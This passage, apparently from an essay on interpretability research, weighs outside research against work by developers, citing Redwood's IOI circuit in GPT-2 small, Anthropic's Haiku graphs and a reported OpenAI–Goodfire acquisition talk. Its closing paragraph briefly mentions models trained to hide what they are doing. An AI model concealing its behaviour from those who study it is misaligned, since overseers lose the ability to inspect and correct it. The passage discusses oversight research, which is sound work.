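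One argument for outside research is that it lets people other than developers choose the questions. Lindsey says that over the past year Anthropic's team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully decomposing models towards work that should help with safety within about 18 months. That may well be right for a company that has to investigate its own models' misbehavior. But if only developers could do this research, a line of work might end whenever their priorities changed. Outside groups change direction too, but when Redwood did, other people were able to continue the IOI work because GPT-2 small's weights were public.

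The Redwood case is most persuasive as an example of public correction, because later researchers could test the circuit themselves and show where its 87% score was misleading. Nobody outside Anthropic can run comparable tests on the Haiku graphs, so readers have to rely on the developer's own account of how often the method fails. That account has been fairly candid, but it doesn't replace independent replication.

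Outside criticism also helps the developers. Ameisen and colleagues discuss both Shi's tests and Miller's warning about faithfulness scores, and one of their co-authors, Callum McDougall, had earlier worked on copy suppression in GPT-2 small. Such exchanges make the boundary between outside researchers and developers less clear, and an acquisition could shift it further. OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. If OpenAI bought Goodfire, one of the few outside groups to have studied a trillion-parameter model would become part of a developer.

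How much outsiders can learn about closed models from open ones depends on which mechanisms the models share. Schiffman's results give reason to expect shared mechanisms for skills that almost any language model learns from ordinary text, such as keeping track of who gave what to whom. They give much less reason to expect them for behavior that comes from one developer's own training, such as refusing requests or hiding what the model is doing. To study that behavior, researchers would need access to the model in question.
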